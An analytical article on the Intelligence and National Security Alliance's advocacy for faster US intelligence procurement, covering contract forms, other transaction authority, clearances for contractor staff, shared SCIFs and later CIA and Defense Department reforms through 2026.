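# The Intelligence and National Security Alliance on acquisition reform and commercial AI in US intelligence

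## What INSA is and how intelligence agencies buy technology

The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA) is a nonprofit trade association in Arlington, Virginia. Its members include academics, current and former officials, and companies that work for US intelligence agencies. Since about 2010 it has argued that those agencies buy commercial technology too slowly. Its earlier complaints were about services and cloud computing, and later ones also cover artificial intelligence (AI).

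The buyers are the 18 government organizations that make up the intelligence community (IC), among them the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates them and sets common policy. Congress authorizes their spending and writes rules for them in an annual law, the Intelligence Authorization Act (IAA). Congress often passes the IAA as part of a larger bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* records that the fiscal 2026 act became one division of that year's defense authorization act.

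### Members, money and authorship

INSA's *AI Action Plan Input*, a 2025 submission to the federal government, reports more than 175 member organizations and more than 4,000 individual and associate members. By January 2026, when it announced new directors, INSA had more than 180 corporate members (INSA, 2026). Of the 44 companies that joined in fiscal 2024, 23 were small businesses, according to INSA's *FY 2024 Annual Report*. INSA's *Who We Are* lists current and former intelligence and military leaders among the members.

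Letitia Long chairs the 18-member board, and Suzanne Wilson Heckenberg, the president, runs the staff. The seven directors who joined in January 2026 work for GDIT, CACI, Peraton, Parsons, Amentum, AT&T and Enabled Intelligence, all of which sell to the government. One of the directors they replaced worked for Amazon Web Services, a large cloud computing supplier.

For tax purposes INSA is a business league, the category that also covers chambers of commerce. ProPublica's *Intelligence And National Security Alliance Inc*, a compilation of its tax filings, shows revenue of $4.18 million in the year to September 2024, about twice the 2011 figure. INSA reported no contributions that year and earned 99.9% of its revenue from "program services", a heading that does not separate membership dues from event income. Its revenue therefore comes from what it sells to members, sponsors and event attendees,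 but the filings do not show how much comes from contractors.

INSA does its policy work through councils, groups of members who meet on one subject and publish white papers. INSA's *FY22 Annual Report* lists nine, on subjects that include acquisition management, security policy, insider threats and technology. They held 48 meetings that year and published eight papers. A later INSA membership page lists eight councils and subcommittees, and INSA added a council on space intelligence in March 2026 (INSA, 2026). INSA also runs the Intelligence and National Security Summit with AFCEA, another association in the defense field. More than 1,800 people attended the two-day summit in 2022, which included a panel of directors and deputy directors from the six largest agencies.

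INSA's *Improving Acquisition of Services in the Intelligence Community* (2017) credits the 12 members of its Acquisition Management Council by name, and seven of them came from contractors. Ellen McCarthy of Noblis-NSP chaired the council, and Howard Weitzner of Accenture Federal Services was vice chair. The other five contractor employees came from Vencore, General Dynamics Information Technology, SAIC, Fulcrum and BAE Systems. Three more members came from the Professional Services Council (a trade association), The Potomac Advocates and the RAND Corporation (a research organization), and two gave no employer. No member listed a government agency, though the council thanked an ODNI official, Kevin Meiners, for help.

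INSA has a conflict of interest because its members sell to the agencies it advises, and most of the changes it recommends would make selling easier or cheaper for them. *Role of Private Corporations in the Intelligence Community*, a background sheet from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes the broader criticism that contractors owe their duty to their employers and not to the government. INSA has also proposed roles for itself. The 2017 council wanted ODNI to set up a business advisory panel with groups "such as INSA", and the 2025 submission suggested a similar role for INSA in public-private AI consortia.

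INSA's case for being heard is that contractors run into problems that officials miss. In May 2026 INSA (2026) and five other industry associations sent Congress a joint letter on the next IAA, and Heckenberg said that members "face every day administrative and contractual bottlenecks". The argument has some merit, because a company with contracts at five agencies has to satisfy five security offices, while an official at any one of them sees only that agency's practice. ODNI evidently valued industry's view, since its assistant director for acquisition asked for the 2017 paper. The council based that paper on three roundtable discussions, one of them with the agencies' own senior procurement executives. Such discussions are good evidence of what frustrates people on both sides of a contract, but much weaker evidence of how much time or expense a particular rule adds.

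### From a company to an analyst's computer

Suppose a company sells AI software that summarizes foreign-language documents, and an intelligence agency wants its analysts to use it on a classified network. The analysts can use it only after several approvals, and INSA objects to some of these far more than others. Larry Hanauer, then INSA's vice president for policy, set out most of the objections in an October 2022 op-ed, which INSA (2022) attached to a letter to the congressional intelligence committees.

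The company first has to learn that the agency is buying. Agencies announce some contracts publicly and others only in classified form, and a firm without a secure room to read the classified announcements will not know those contracts exist.

The agency then requests bids, usually with a statement of work (SOW), which specifies the tasks, inputs and level of effort. INSA prefers a statement of objectives (SOO), which states the results wanted and leaves the method to the bidder, and argues for that change at length in its 2017 paper. Hanauer also blamed a shortage of people. He said the number of government contracting officers was about 20% below full staffing and that those in post were relatively inexperienced, which makes it harder for them to turn a program manager's needs into clear specifications. Agencies can sometimes instead use other transaction authority (OTA), a legal power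 to make agreements, often for prototypes, outside most standard procurement rules. An OTA agreement can shorten contracting, but the security approvals are still required.

Those approvals are separate for people, companies, rooms and software. Employees who will handle secrets need personnel clearances, and a company cannot apply for these unless an agency sponsors each person. Hanauer complained that agencies, with few exceptions, sponsor only staff who work directly on a contract, which leaves out executives, lawyers and billing staff who support many contracts at once. Clearances also transfer slowly when people change jobs. A July 2025 op-ed by two leaders of INSA's security council, listed in INSA's *Latest News*, called on agencies to streamline transfers between and within agencies.

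The company itself needs a facility clearance, which is a determination that the firm, rather than its building, is eligible to receive classified information. The room or building used for classified work needs facility accreditation, the government's formal approval of the space. For the most closely held material, the space must be a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Inspectors check features such as walls, locks and alarms, as well as compliance with TEMPEST, the standards for preventing equipment from leaking information through electronic emissions. INSA objects that a company cannot build a SCIF until it holds a contract requiring one, which shuts out newcomers. In its 2026 letter, INSA also complains that agencies interpret TEMPEST standards inconsistently and dispute one another's accreditations, which causes costly delays.

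A company could put off some of this by doing its early work outside the classified system. Hanauer argued that agencies had learned during the pandemic how much work, including software development, could be done that way. An AI company could build and demonstrate most of its product in an ordinary office with uncleared staff, and bring in cleared people for the parts that involve classified data.

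The software still needs an authorization to operate (ATO), an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running it on a government network. The official reviews how the developers built and tested the system, what data it will handle and which weaknesses remain, then decides whether the agency can accept them. Neither the 2022 op-ed nor INSA's summary of the 2026 letter mentions ATOs. This is a notable gap in advice about adopting commercial technology, because all software needs an ATO, regardless of who sells it.

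Deployment comes last. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a product that commercial customers use through a website needs its own copy inside the network and hardware to run it. Each new version also has to be moved onto the network. AI companies replace their models often, so an analyst's copy can fall behind the public one even after every approval has been granted.

INSA places the trouble mainly at the start of this sequence, in contracting, clearances and secure rooms. Hanauer gave no figure in days or dollars for any of these delays, so readers can't tell from the op-ed which fix would get software to analysts soonest.

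### What ODNI can order

ODNI controls less of this sequence than its name suggests. According to an ODNI (2011) fact sheet, the Director oversees the budget of the National Intelligence Program and sets direction "through policies and budgets". That program is the larger of two intelligence budgets, at $73.3 billion in fiscal 2025 according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The other is the Defense Department's Military Intelligence Program. The Director also sets clearance policy across the government, which is why INSA's complaint to Congress about executives and lawyers requested a new ODNI policy.

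ODNI binds the 18 intelligence organizations mainly through Intelligence Community Directives. The Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community and Its Use of Contractors* (2015) describes one example, Directive 612 of October 2009, which required every agency to report each year on its "core" contract personnel, the people who work alongside government staff on intelligence tasks. The agencies reported, but they counted differently. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the inventories of eight civilian agencies, it could not reliably determine how many such contractors they had.

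Each agency chooses what to buy, writes the request, picks the winner, sponsors the clearances and authorizes software for its own networks. INSA's 2017 council accepted this arrangement. It said that agency directors could carry out many of its recommendations, most of them without new legislation, and that ODNI might wish to lead. The association has since asked for more central power over secure rooms. The 2026 letter proposed that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of ODNI, arbitrate when agencies disagree over an accreditation.

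### The 70% figure

Hanauer opened the 2022 op-ed by writing that the IC spends about 70% of its budget on contracts with private companies, or roughly $59 billion in fiscal 2022. The two figures come from different sources, and the percentage is much older.

His link for the percentage leads to a file posted in July 2010 by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that tracks government secrecy. FAS's *July 2010 Intelligence News* (2010) lists a July 19 ODNI release on intelligence contractors, almost certainly the same document, and quotes its statement that 70% of the budget goes on "contracts, not contractors". ODNI was repeating a figure from 2007. Terri Everett, its senior procurement executive, gave a presentation at a Defense Intelligence Agency conference in May of that year, according to *Unveiling US Intel Spending And Contractors* (Waterman, 2007), a report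 for the news agency UPI. The journalist Tim Shorrock obtained the slides and published the 70% figure in the magazine Salon in June.

ODNI then disowned part of the presentation. FAS's *ODNI Dismisses Inadvertent Release of Intel Budget Data* quotes a statement of June 19, 2007, that the bar graphs on the slides were based on a "small, anecdotal sample" of contracting and could not support any breakdown of the budget. The Belfer Center treats this as a retraction of the 70% figure, but the quoted words concern the graphs, and ODNI used the figure in 2010. Still, ODNI has not published the calculation behind it.

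ODNI has been clearer about what the figure includes. A press officer told Shorrock that it covered everything the agencies buy, from pencils to buildings (*The Corporate Takeover of U.S. Intelligence*). An official speaking for ODNI (2008) added heat, power and computers. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much intelligence work the agencies have outsourced. Contractors made up 27% of the IC workforce in fiscal 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hanauer keeps to this distinction, writing of contracts for "everything from satellites to janitorial services". But the total includes a lot of spending that has little to do with adopting new technology.

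The $59 billion comes from multiplying a budget total by 70%. Hanauer wrote on October 18, 2022, before the government published its final totals for the year. ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure for 2022 National Intelligence Program* (2022) gave $65.7 billion on October 31. The Pentagon announced $24.1 billion for the military program the next day, Bertuca (2022) reported in *DOD reveals $24B military intelligence program budget for FY-22*. The table applies the 70% to those totals and to the two sets of figures available when Hanauer wrote.

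| Budget, in billions of dollars | National program | Military program | Total | 70% of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021, appropriated | 60.8 | 23.3 | 84.1 | 58.9 |
| Fiscal 2022, requested | 62.3 | 23.3 | 85.6 | 59.9 |
| Fiscal 2022, appropriated | 65.7 | 24.1 | 89.8 | 62.9 |

The closest match is the fiscal 2021 budget, so Hanauer may have applied the percentage to it or rounded down from the 2022 request. The op-ed's figure is about $4 billion below what its percentage implies for fiscal 2022. The error is small, and it understates a market that INSA has an interest in making look large.

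The age of the percentage matters more, and nobody outside the government can correct for it. ODNI publishes the program's total but almost no breakdown. Public contract records don't supply the missing detail. Bloomberg Government's *Intelligence Contractors Vying for Slimmer Spy Budget in FY 2021* found only $3 billion in them for the NSA and two other large agencies since fiscal 2017, and no data for the CIA. If the true share had changed by ten percentage points in the 15 years after Everett's slides, the fiscal 2022 figure would be about $9 billion too high or too low.

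## How contracts are written: the 2017 paper on buying services

In 2010 INSA doubted that new procurement rules would fix intelligence programs that ran late and over budget. Its paper with AFCEA, *Intelligence Community Acquisition & Development*, dealt instead with the political and social conditions for success. By some counts the Pentagon had gone through 14 rounds of acquisition reform since 1971, and the two associations found it hard to name an intelligence technology program that had done better as a result. They blamed distrust between government and industry, and a budget process in which program managers risked losing their programs if they gave honest cost estimates. They wanted Congress and the agencies to accept technical risk and to stop changing the process so often.

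Seven years later, INSA's Acquisition Management Council proposed ten changes to the acquisition process. The subject had narrowed from large new systems to services such as software, information technology and advice. INSA reported that services made up 45% of Defense Department contract obligations in fiscal 2014 and 68% in the rest of the government. The council thought a process built for buying hardware was poorly suited to buying services.

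### Three roundtables and ten recommendations

ODNI had asked how agencies could better manage "high-end services contracts". The council put the question to experts from industry and academia, to the agencies' senior acquisition executives, and to chief executives with experience of intelligence work. It sorted their answers into seven themes:

- weak collaboration between contracting staff and the people who use what they buy
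- inconsistent use of performance-based contracts
- difficulty awarding contracts on overall value
- poor records of past performance
- quality and innovation
- guarded communication with industry
- a growing number of protests, in which losing bidders formally challenge an award

Participants from both the agencies and companies told the council that end users and technical experts had too small a role in purchases, and self-interest does not easily explain their agreement.

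Companies believed that agencies increasingly gave contracts to the cheapest acceptable bidder, while agency executives said this now rarely happened. The council cited a 2014 GAO report, which found that the Defense Department used the lowest-price method for an estimated 36% of its contracts of $25 million or more in fiscal 2013, a higher share than in 2009. The council had no figures for the IC but assumed a similar trend, and so sided with the companies. It may be right, since several intelligence agencies belong to the Defense Department.

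| | Recommendation | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for outcomes, using SOOs, instead of specifying inputs | Agencies |
| 2 | Measure performance by service level agreements that bidders write | Agencies and contractors |
| 3 | Choose the best technical proposal within an acceptable price range | Agencies |
| 4 | Build a shared IC database of contractor performance | ODNI |
| 5 | Match a contract's first period to its milestones | Agencies |
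| 6 | Let contractors and others review how agencies buy | ODNI |
| 7 | Put users, technical experts and contracting staff on one team | Agencies |
| 8 | File fewer meritless protests, and explain awards better | Contractors and agencies |
| 9 | Brief agency directors regularly on large purchases | Agencies |
| 10 | Set up an outside business panel | ODNI and industry groups |

### Paying for hours and paying for results

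The council's main complaint was that agencies buy services by the hour. They often prescribe the level of effort and even the job categories and skills, based mainly on the expiring contract. A contractor paid by the hour earns more by working more hours, and the next contract repeats the old staffing even if the need has changed. The council expected statements of objectives to bring more varied proposals, because detailed requirements lead every company to bid nearly the same thing.

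An invented example shows how the incentives change. An agency needs to translate 72,000 pages of foreign-language documents a year. Its SOW calls for 20 linguists working 1,800 hours each, billed at $100 an hour. Each linguist translates two pages an hour and costs the contractor $90 an hour. The contractor could buy translation software for $1 million a year. Linguists would then only check and correct the output, at six pages an hour. Under a SOO, the agency would ask for accurate translations within two days, and the winning bidder would offer to provide them for a fixed $3 million.

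| Invented example, in millions of dollars a year | Agency pays | Contractor's cost | Contractor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOW, without software | 3.60 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| SOW, with software | 1.20 | 2.08 | −0.88 |
| SOO, without software | 3.00 | 3.24 | −0.24 |
| SOO, with software | 3.00 | 2.08 | 0.92 |

Under the SOW, the contractor would lose $880,000 by buying the software, so it keeps the 20 linguists. Under the SOO, the same purchase earns it a profit of $920,000, and the agency saves $600,000 on its original bill. The difference is largely due to the fixed price, since a contractor working under a SOO but still paid by the hour would have the same incentive as before to keep the linguists.

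A fixed price also gives the contractor a new reason to skip work. Suppose it saves $180,000 by skipping 2,000 hours of checking. The council's safeguard is a service level agreement, which sets a measurable standard, explains how to monitor it and provides a remedy for failure, such as free repairs, credits or refunds. Say the agreement allows two serious errors per 100 pages in a monthly sample and takes $25,000 off the bill for each month over that limit. Skipping the checks still pays unless the agency catches the excess errors in at least eight months of the year. Someone at the agency who reads the language has to check each sample and decide whether a misspelled name is as serious as a missing "not".

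The main objection to buying results is that they are hard to define and measure, and the council's model standard has this problem. INSA offered software code that is "98% void of any security vulnerabilities" as a clear metric, but the council did not explain what the 98% is a percentage of, and nobody can count vulnerabilities they have not found. It also suggested tracking the number of help desk tickets and how long they take to close, which would reward a contractor for closing tickets too early.

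The council proposed that bidders write the service level agreements, drawing on measures they use with private customers, and that the agency judge the agreements as part of each bid. Competition should then discourage bidders from setting easy targets. The council also wanted agency leaders to explain their goals to contracting staff, and users and technical experts to join the buying team. It cited a 2001 GAO review of eight cases, which found that such teams often halved development time.

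These safeguards seem adequate for translation or computer support, but they are less convincing for intelligence analysis, where good work may have no result that anyone can count. The council gave no example of an intelligence agency that had moved from SOWs to SOOs, and did not compare cost or quality before and after such a move.

### Choosing a winner and keeping one

SOOs also make bids harder to compare, because each company proposes something different. An agency can make a lowest-price award, taking the cheapest bid that meets a minimum technical standard, or a best-value award, in which it may pay more for a better proposal. The council accepted that price should usually decide between near-identical bids for routine services. For complex technology, it wanted agencies to set an acceptable price range and take the highest-rated proposal within it, as a buying office at the General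 Services Administration regularly does. Companies told the council that some agencies seemed less likely to choose a better proposal once it cost over 5% to 10% more than an acceptable rival, which gave bidders little reason to invest in quality.

The proposal is weakest on cost. If bidders know the price range and that the contract will be awarded on quality, they have little reason to bid below the top of the range. The council relied on the government's independent cost estimate to set the range, but earlier in the paper it had complained that this estimate is often based only on the expiring contract. It replied that commercial technology has market prices to check against, but conceded that the method works less well for heavily customized systems and staffing contracts.

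The council also wanted longer contracts. One year had become the default for a contract's first, or base, period. INSA proposed tying its length to a milestone, so a system that takes 18 months to install would get an 18-month base period. The agency's optional extensions would also last 18 months, since a complex competition can outlast a one-year extension. Contractors would have longer to recover their investment, and agencies would run fewer competitions. The council acknowledged that this puts more risk on the government, and proposed exit points for poor performance.

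Agencies generally could not tell one another how a contractor had performed, partly because of classification. The shared database would hold standard performance questionnaires in one place, so a company that did well at one agency could use its record to win work at another. But the database and longer contracts would both favor companies that already hold intelligence contracts. Longer contracts come up for competition less often, and a newcomer would have no record in the database.

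### Protests and the advisory panel

When an agency relies more on judgment, losing bidders have more to dispute. The council treated protests as a separate problem and did not consider whether its other recommendations might lead to more of them. To reduce protests, it recommended giving companies better information, including fuller answers before bids are due and debriefings in which evaluators explain the decision in person. It thought some companies protest only to find out why they lost.

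The council also gave advice that would cost some members money. A company that loses a contract it already holds can file a protest and keep working for about three more months while the agency suspends the new award. For the contractor in the translation example, that is worth $900,000 in revenue under the SOW. The council told companies to stop filing protests mainly to delay a successor, and suggested publicizing protest statistics to make them hesitate. It proposed no penalty, relying instead on companies' reluctance to team up with a firm that often files weak protests.

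The advisory panel, by contrast, would have served INSA itself. The council modeled it on the Defense Business Board, whose members the Secretary of Defense appoints, and called it independent. That is hard to accept, because INSA and similar groups would help set up the panel, which would advise on buying from their members. INSA could also have had a role in two other recommendations. An outside association could host the protest statistics, and a "trusted non-Government organization" would host anonymous reviews of the agencies.

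### The pandemic paper and the turn to OTAs

In August 2020 the council reported that the pandemic had slowed intelligence contracting more than contracting elsewhere in government, the reverse of what happened after the September 11 attacks (INSA, *New Paper Examines Impact of COVID on IC Acquisition*, 2020). Federal News Network asked Howard Weitzner, by then the council's chair, how the council had measured the slowdown. He described a discussion among industry leaders in early May and gave no count of contracts.

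His explanation was plausible. Staff who handle classified material had little experience of working from home and lacked the tools for it. Some agencies had people work alternating weeks, and it took time to get everyone on a program onto the same shift. Weitzner said the situation had largely stabilized by the time of the interview, so the paper is better evidence of a temporary disruption than of a lasting fault in procurement.

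Weitzner again recommended statements of objectives, along with as many fixed-price contracts as possible because they move risk to the contractor. Ten years earlier, AFCEA and INSA had warned that fixed prices on development programs would lead to low bids, then delays and poor performance. The two positions are compatible if agencies use fixed prices only for services and products that already exist. That distinction is hard to make for commercial software that a vendor still has to adapt for classified use.

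Hanauer's 2022 op-ed repeated the call for SOOs. Two years later, INSA's *Building a Secure Tomorrow*, a memo to the incoming Trump administration, called for wider use of OTAs and for "dedicated innovation pipelines" to bring in AI and other new technology. The memo contains no figures on how often agencies used OTAs or explanation of what held them back. A lack of legal authority cannot have been the whole obstacle, because the statute on the Director of National Intelligence's powers already had a paragraph on other transaction authority when Congress renumbered it in the law that carried the fiscal 2024 IAA, according to notes to the statute reproduced on the website CustomsMobile.

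### What the agencies did later

The largest change since then is at the CIA, which in February 2026 announced an acquisition framework with central vetting of vendors, a faster process for authorizing software and clear routes for bringing in prototypes (CIA, 2026). ClearanceJobs reported from that year's Intelligence and National Security Summit that the agency is also expanding its use of OTAs. The prototype routes and OTAs match INSA's 2024 memo. The 2017 recommendations did not include vendor vetting or software authorization.

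Efstathia Fragogiannis, the CIA's chief procurement officer, told the summit that the average acquisition had fallen from two or three years to six months since November 2025, when Fragogiannis joined the agency. GovCIO's *IC Agencies ‘Operate in the Gray’ to Accelerate Acquisition* attributes this partly to fewer internal reviews, and about 90% of the CIA's acquisitions now skip some of them, according to ClearanceJobs. The improvement may be large, but the six-month figure could overstate it. No purchase that began after November 2025 could yet have taken two years, so the average for those already completed would be short whatever the CIA had changed. The 2017 paper did not ask for fewer reviews, and its proposals would have added regular briefings for agency directors.

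The CIA's announcement doesn't credit INSA, and there are other explanations for the overhaul. Fragogiannis came from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and an opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Community’s Acquisition Revolution*, interprets the overhaul as an attempt to import DARPA's methods. Bloomberg Government's *CIA Looks to Speed Up Access to New Tech* (2026) gives competition with China as the motive. The CIA was also seeking out technology companies long before INSA's papers. In 1999 it launched In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in startups, according to Washington Technology's *CIA announces new acquisition framework to speed tech adoption* (2026).

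Other speakers at the summit expressed views closer to those in the 2017 paper. Tammy Griffith, the NSA's senior acquisition executive, advised buyers not to delay a purchase to perfect its requirements, since they can modify the contract later. Colonel Timothy Trimailo wanted fewer prescriptive requirements and more attention to the "end state", which is the reasoning behind a SOO. He runs the Space Force's Commercial Space Office, so his remarks are weak evidence of what intelligence agencies do.

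Griffith also said that the fiscal year often starts on October 1 without a full-year budget, and that temporary funding may cover only 87 days of software that a vendor sells by the year. Longer contracts do not solve this problem, and the NSA has responded by moving some awards to January, GovCIO reported. INSA wanted contract periods to follow a project's milestones, but the NSA has had to schedule them around Congress's budget process.

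INSA co-hosts the summit, so these officials meet its members. But neither GovCIO nor ClearanceJobs reports any of them crediting INSA for a change, and the preference for specifying outcomes is older than the 2017 paper. INSA itself quoted President George W. Bush telling procurement officials to set the results and leave the method to the contractor. Pressure for change also came from elsewhere in government. In February 2026, 31 departures from standard procurement rules took effect across the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, according to a Naval Postgraduate School newsletter (2026).

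Congress did much less for intelligence procurement. The fiscal 2026 defense act made a major push on defense acquisition, according to MeriTalk, but the Intelligence Authorization Act inside it has no section on SOOs, OTAs or best-value awards. In U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the section on the CIA's procurement authorities only corrects a cross-reference. Another section requires model contract terms for AI. The House committee's version, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), had a section headed "Intelligence acquisition enhancement", but the final law has no section with that heading. The House version would also have abolished advisory boards at two intelligence agencies, whereas INSA had proposed creating a new panel.

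The most relevant provision that passed requires ODNI and five large agencies to measure how well they adopt new technology and to brief Congress on the results within a year. Those results could begin to provide the evidence that the council's paper lacked, though INSA did not propose this requirement in 2017.

The next bill may move further from INSA's advice. Less than two years after INSA asked for dedicated innovation pipelines, the bill would repeal the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

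## Clearances, secure workspace and small companies

Better contract terms help only the companies that can bid. Larry Hanauer's October 2022 op-ed, published by Federal News Network, therefore went beyond the wording of contracts. It made five proposals to intelligence agencies:

- write requests for bids as SOOs
- clear company staff whose work supports many contracts
- allow more unclassified and remote work
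- pay for SCIFs that several companies can share
- recruit, train and keep more contracting officers

Hanauer called the last of these the most complex, and suggested higher starting grades and staff exchanges with private companies. The proposal on remote work also covered some classified tasks. Contracts often require people to work in the agency's own secure building, but an employee who lives far away could instead work in an accredited facility near home.

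### A room to win a contract, and a contract to get a room

The op-ed's argument about small companies rests on two rules that block each other:

1. An agency issues a classified request for bids.
2. A company needs access to a SCIF to read the request and write a classified proposal.
3. The company can build and certify its own SCIF only if it holds a contract that requires one.
4. Without a SCIF it cannot bid, so it cannot win the contract that would let it build one.

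Hanauer told Federal News Network that small businesses without a SCIF typically become subcontractors to a prime contractor, the company that deals directly with the agency, because the prime already has one. This gets a startup some work, but the prime decides whether to include the startup's product and on what terms, and may sell a competing product.

The cost of secure space also favors large contractors. In this invented example, a contract would earn $1.5 million before that cost, and every bidder has a one-in-five chance of winning.

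| Bidder | Cost of secure space | Average result per bid |
|---|---|---|
| Startup that builds a SCIF before bidding | $1 million | Loses $700,000 |
| Startup that rents shared space | $50,000 to bid, $300,000 more if it wins | Gains $190,000 |
| Large contractor with space in its own SCIF | Nothing extra | Gains $300,000 |

Even if companies were allowed to build SCIFs without a contract, doing so would be a bad investment for this startup. Hanauer asked for shared space instead because it would help.

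The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, a proposal for a Pentagon pilot program, adds that contracting officers with urgent needs often consider only vendors that already have classified facilities. It also cites a survey of more than 800 companies, published in the Texas National Security Review in January 2024, in which 44% ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. This supports INSA's view from outside its membership, but the survey covered defense and commercial companies generally and measured their opinions of the barrier, not the time or money they spent on it.

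### Why the government restricts secure space

ODNI had argued against shared SCIFs in a 2020 report quoted by Federal News Network. Agencies tie each SCIF's certification to a contract because the work differs between contracts. A room secure enough for one agency's information may not be secure enough for another's, or may need a different classified computer system. ODNI thought that meeting several agencies' requirements in one place would bring "prohibitive costs". It also objected to spending inspectors' time on rooms that no agency had said it needed, and said that shared SCIFs would conflict with several laws and regulations.

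The security argument against shared SCIFs is serious. Employees of rival companies, working on different secrets, could end up in the same building, and someone would have to keep each group away from the others' material.

ODNI's fairness argument is less convincing. It said that providing a company with classified space without a specific reason would give it an unfair advantage over competitors. That is a fair objection to accrediting a private SCIF for one favored startup. But companies with SCIFs already have that advantage, and a room open to any eligible company would reduce it.

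The company itself also needs a facility clearance. *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the process. A government agency or a cleared prime contractor has to sponsor the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's structure, its integrity and any foreign ownership or influence. A company can hold a "non-possessing" clearance, which lets it work with classified material at someone else's site but not keep any at its own. Shared SCIFs would be most useful to companies in this position, but a startup would still need a sponsor to get a clearance.

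### Shared SCIFs since 2018

Before INSA's op-ed, section 1628 of the fiscal 2018 defense authorization act had directed the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to create processes for shared SCIFs, so that small businesses and companies new to defense work could find affordable secure space. Hanauer complained that almost five years later "only a handful exist".

The op-ed presents this as slow progress and does not mention that ODNI concluded in 2020 that a new approach was not needed. ODNI said existing policy already let companies reuse and share accredited rooms as far as security allowed. Delay was only part of the problem, because ODNI also disagreed with the idea.

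INSA later argued for shared space on different grounds, as a way to recruit and keep staff. *Reimagining the SCIF Life* (2023), a paper from an INSA council on the intelligence workforce, recommended "We-Work" SCIFs alongside pay incentives of about 25%, soundproof phone booths and better food for night shifts. The paper reported that some companies were already offering SCIF space as a hosted service, but it didn't discuss small companies' access to contracts. Its evidence on recruitment was thin, and included a remark by one SCIF manager at an INSA forum. One line of INSA's 2024 transition memo also mentioned "We-Work" SCIFs as a recruitment measure.

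Supporters of shared SCIFs also disagree about who should pay. Hanauer wanted intelligence agencies to pay for building, certifying and operating them. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that its pilot would cost the Defense Department nothing to set up, because commercial operators would supply the space. That seems optimistic, since the department would still have to inspect the rooms and connect them to classified networks.

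In early September 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced the plan closest to Hanauer's proposal. It plans a Secure Space Network of about 50 mobile SCIFs, with their own information systems, at military bases, centers that advise businesses on selling to the government, and other sites around the country. The department said industry had identified access to classified environments as a major barrier, but its announcement does not mention INSA.

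The network could spare a cleared startup the cost of building its own room. But Burkhart and colleagues point out that companies will still need a facility clearance, and therefore a sponsor, and that it is unclear whether they will have to pay to use the space. The announcement also doesn't say whether the CIA and other agencies outside the Defense Department will accept these rooms for their own contracts. If they insist on their own security measures, the network will face the problem ODNI described in 2020.

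### Clearances for executives, lawyers and security chiefs

A company with a SCIF may still have senior staff who lack the clearances to enter it. Hanauer wanted agencies to give each company doing classified work a minimum number of clearances for such people, plus additional ones equal to a percentage of its total cleared positions. Under a hypothetical formula of three clearances plus 1%, a company with 100 cleared positions would get four, and one with 5,000 would get 53. A startup with no classified work would get none, so the proposal would mainly help established contractors.

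It could still solve a real problem, because a general counsel without a clearance cannot read the classified parts of a contract, and a security chief without one cannot read a classified warning about hackers targeting the company. But every clearance requires the government to investigate someone and adds a person who could leak or mishandle secrets. Tying clearances to contracts gives agencies a simple test of whether a person needs access.

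Hanauer somewhat overstated how rarely such staff get clearances. According to Burkhart and colleagues, a company applying for a facility clearance has to name its key management personnel so that the government can process their clearances. Some top executives therefore get clearances through the company's application. Lawyers, billing staff and others below that level are probably the least likely to have them.

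On October 24, 2022, six days after the op-ed appeared, INSA wrote to the leaders of both congressional intelligence committees in support of Section 506 of the Senate's fiscal 2023 IAA. The section required the Director of National Intelligence to develop a policy allowing clearances for key management and oversight staff who do not bill to individual contracts. The Senate committee had already approved it, and INSA asked Congress to keep it in the final law. The letter included no estimate of how many people lacked clearances and no example of a project that had suffered.

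Congress appears to have kept the requirement in the final act, which became law that December. But in May 2026 INSA and five other associations asked for clear guidelines under which companies could sponsor clearances for "key management and oversight personnel", such as general counsels and chief information security officers. They also widened the request to include extra professionals whom a company might need in an emergency. It is unclear from the associations' announcements whether ODNI had not issued a policy or had issued one that companies found inadequate.

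Independent evidence on clearance delays is poor, partly because the government's data are unreliable. In December 2025 the GAO reported significant problems with the data that agencies send ODNI on how long clearances take and how many investigations they complete. The Senate Intelligence Committee shared those concerns in its August 2026 report on the next IAA. It said clearances for new staff had become faster, but that better data were vital for finding where delays occur and for judging how well agencies accept one another's clearances.

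Congress has given more attention to people who used to hold clearances. The fiscal 2026 IAA, in the text published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025), requires only that the Director study whether people who left an intelligence agency within the past five years could regain access without repeating the full clearance process. They would have to certify that their circumstances had not changed and pass a records check. Such a change would be close to INSA's 2024 request for easier moves between government and industry, and could help companies that hire former officials.

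### Disputes over accreditation

INSA's 2024 memo raised another problem for companies that already have SCIFs. Intelligence and defense agencies had begun to re-examine older facilities against updated technical standards. INSA said the agencies had not explained the new requirements clearly and that companies with working, accredited facilities faced "significant costs" to meet them, though the memo gave no figures.

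The standards were TEMPEST and Intelligence Community Directive 705, which sets the IC's rules for SCIFs. A dispute might begin when a company with a SCIF accredited by one agency wins a contract from a second agency, whose inspector interprets TEMPEST more strictly and asks for extra shielding. The company can pay for the work, find another room or wait while the agencies argue.

In 2024, INSA proposed that ODNI oversee security policy and that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) coordinate requirements across the intelligence and defense agencies, with industry involved. By 2026, INSA and its partners also wanted the NCSC to settle disputes.

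An arbitrator would probably make decisions faster and more consistent, but the resulting single standard could cost companies more than the current arrangement. The NCSC's main concern is foreign spying, so it might often side with the stricter agency. If it chose the looser interpretation and secrets leaked, the agency that owned them would suffer the damage.
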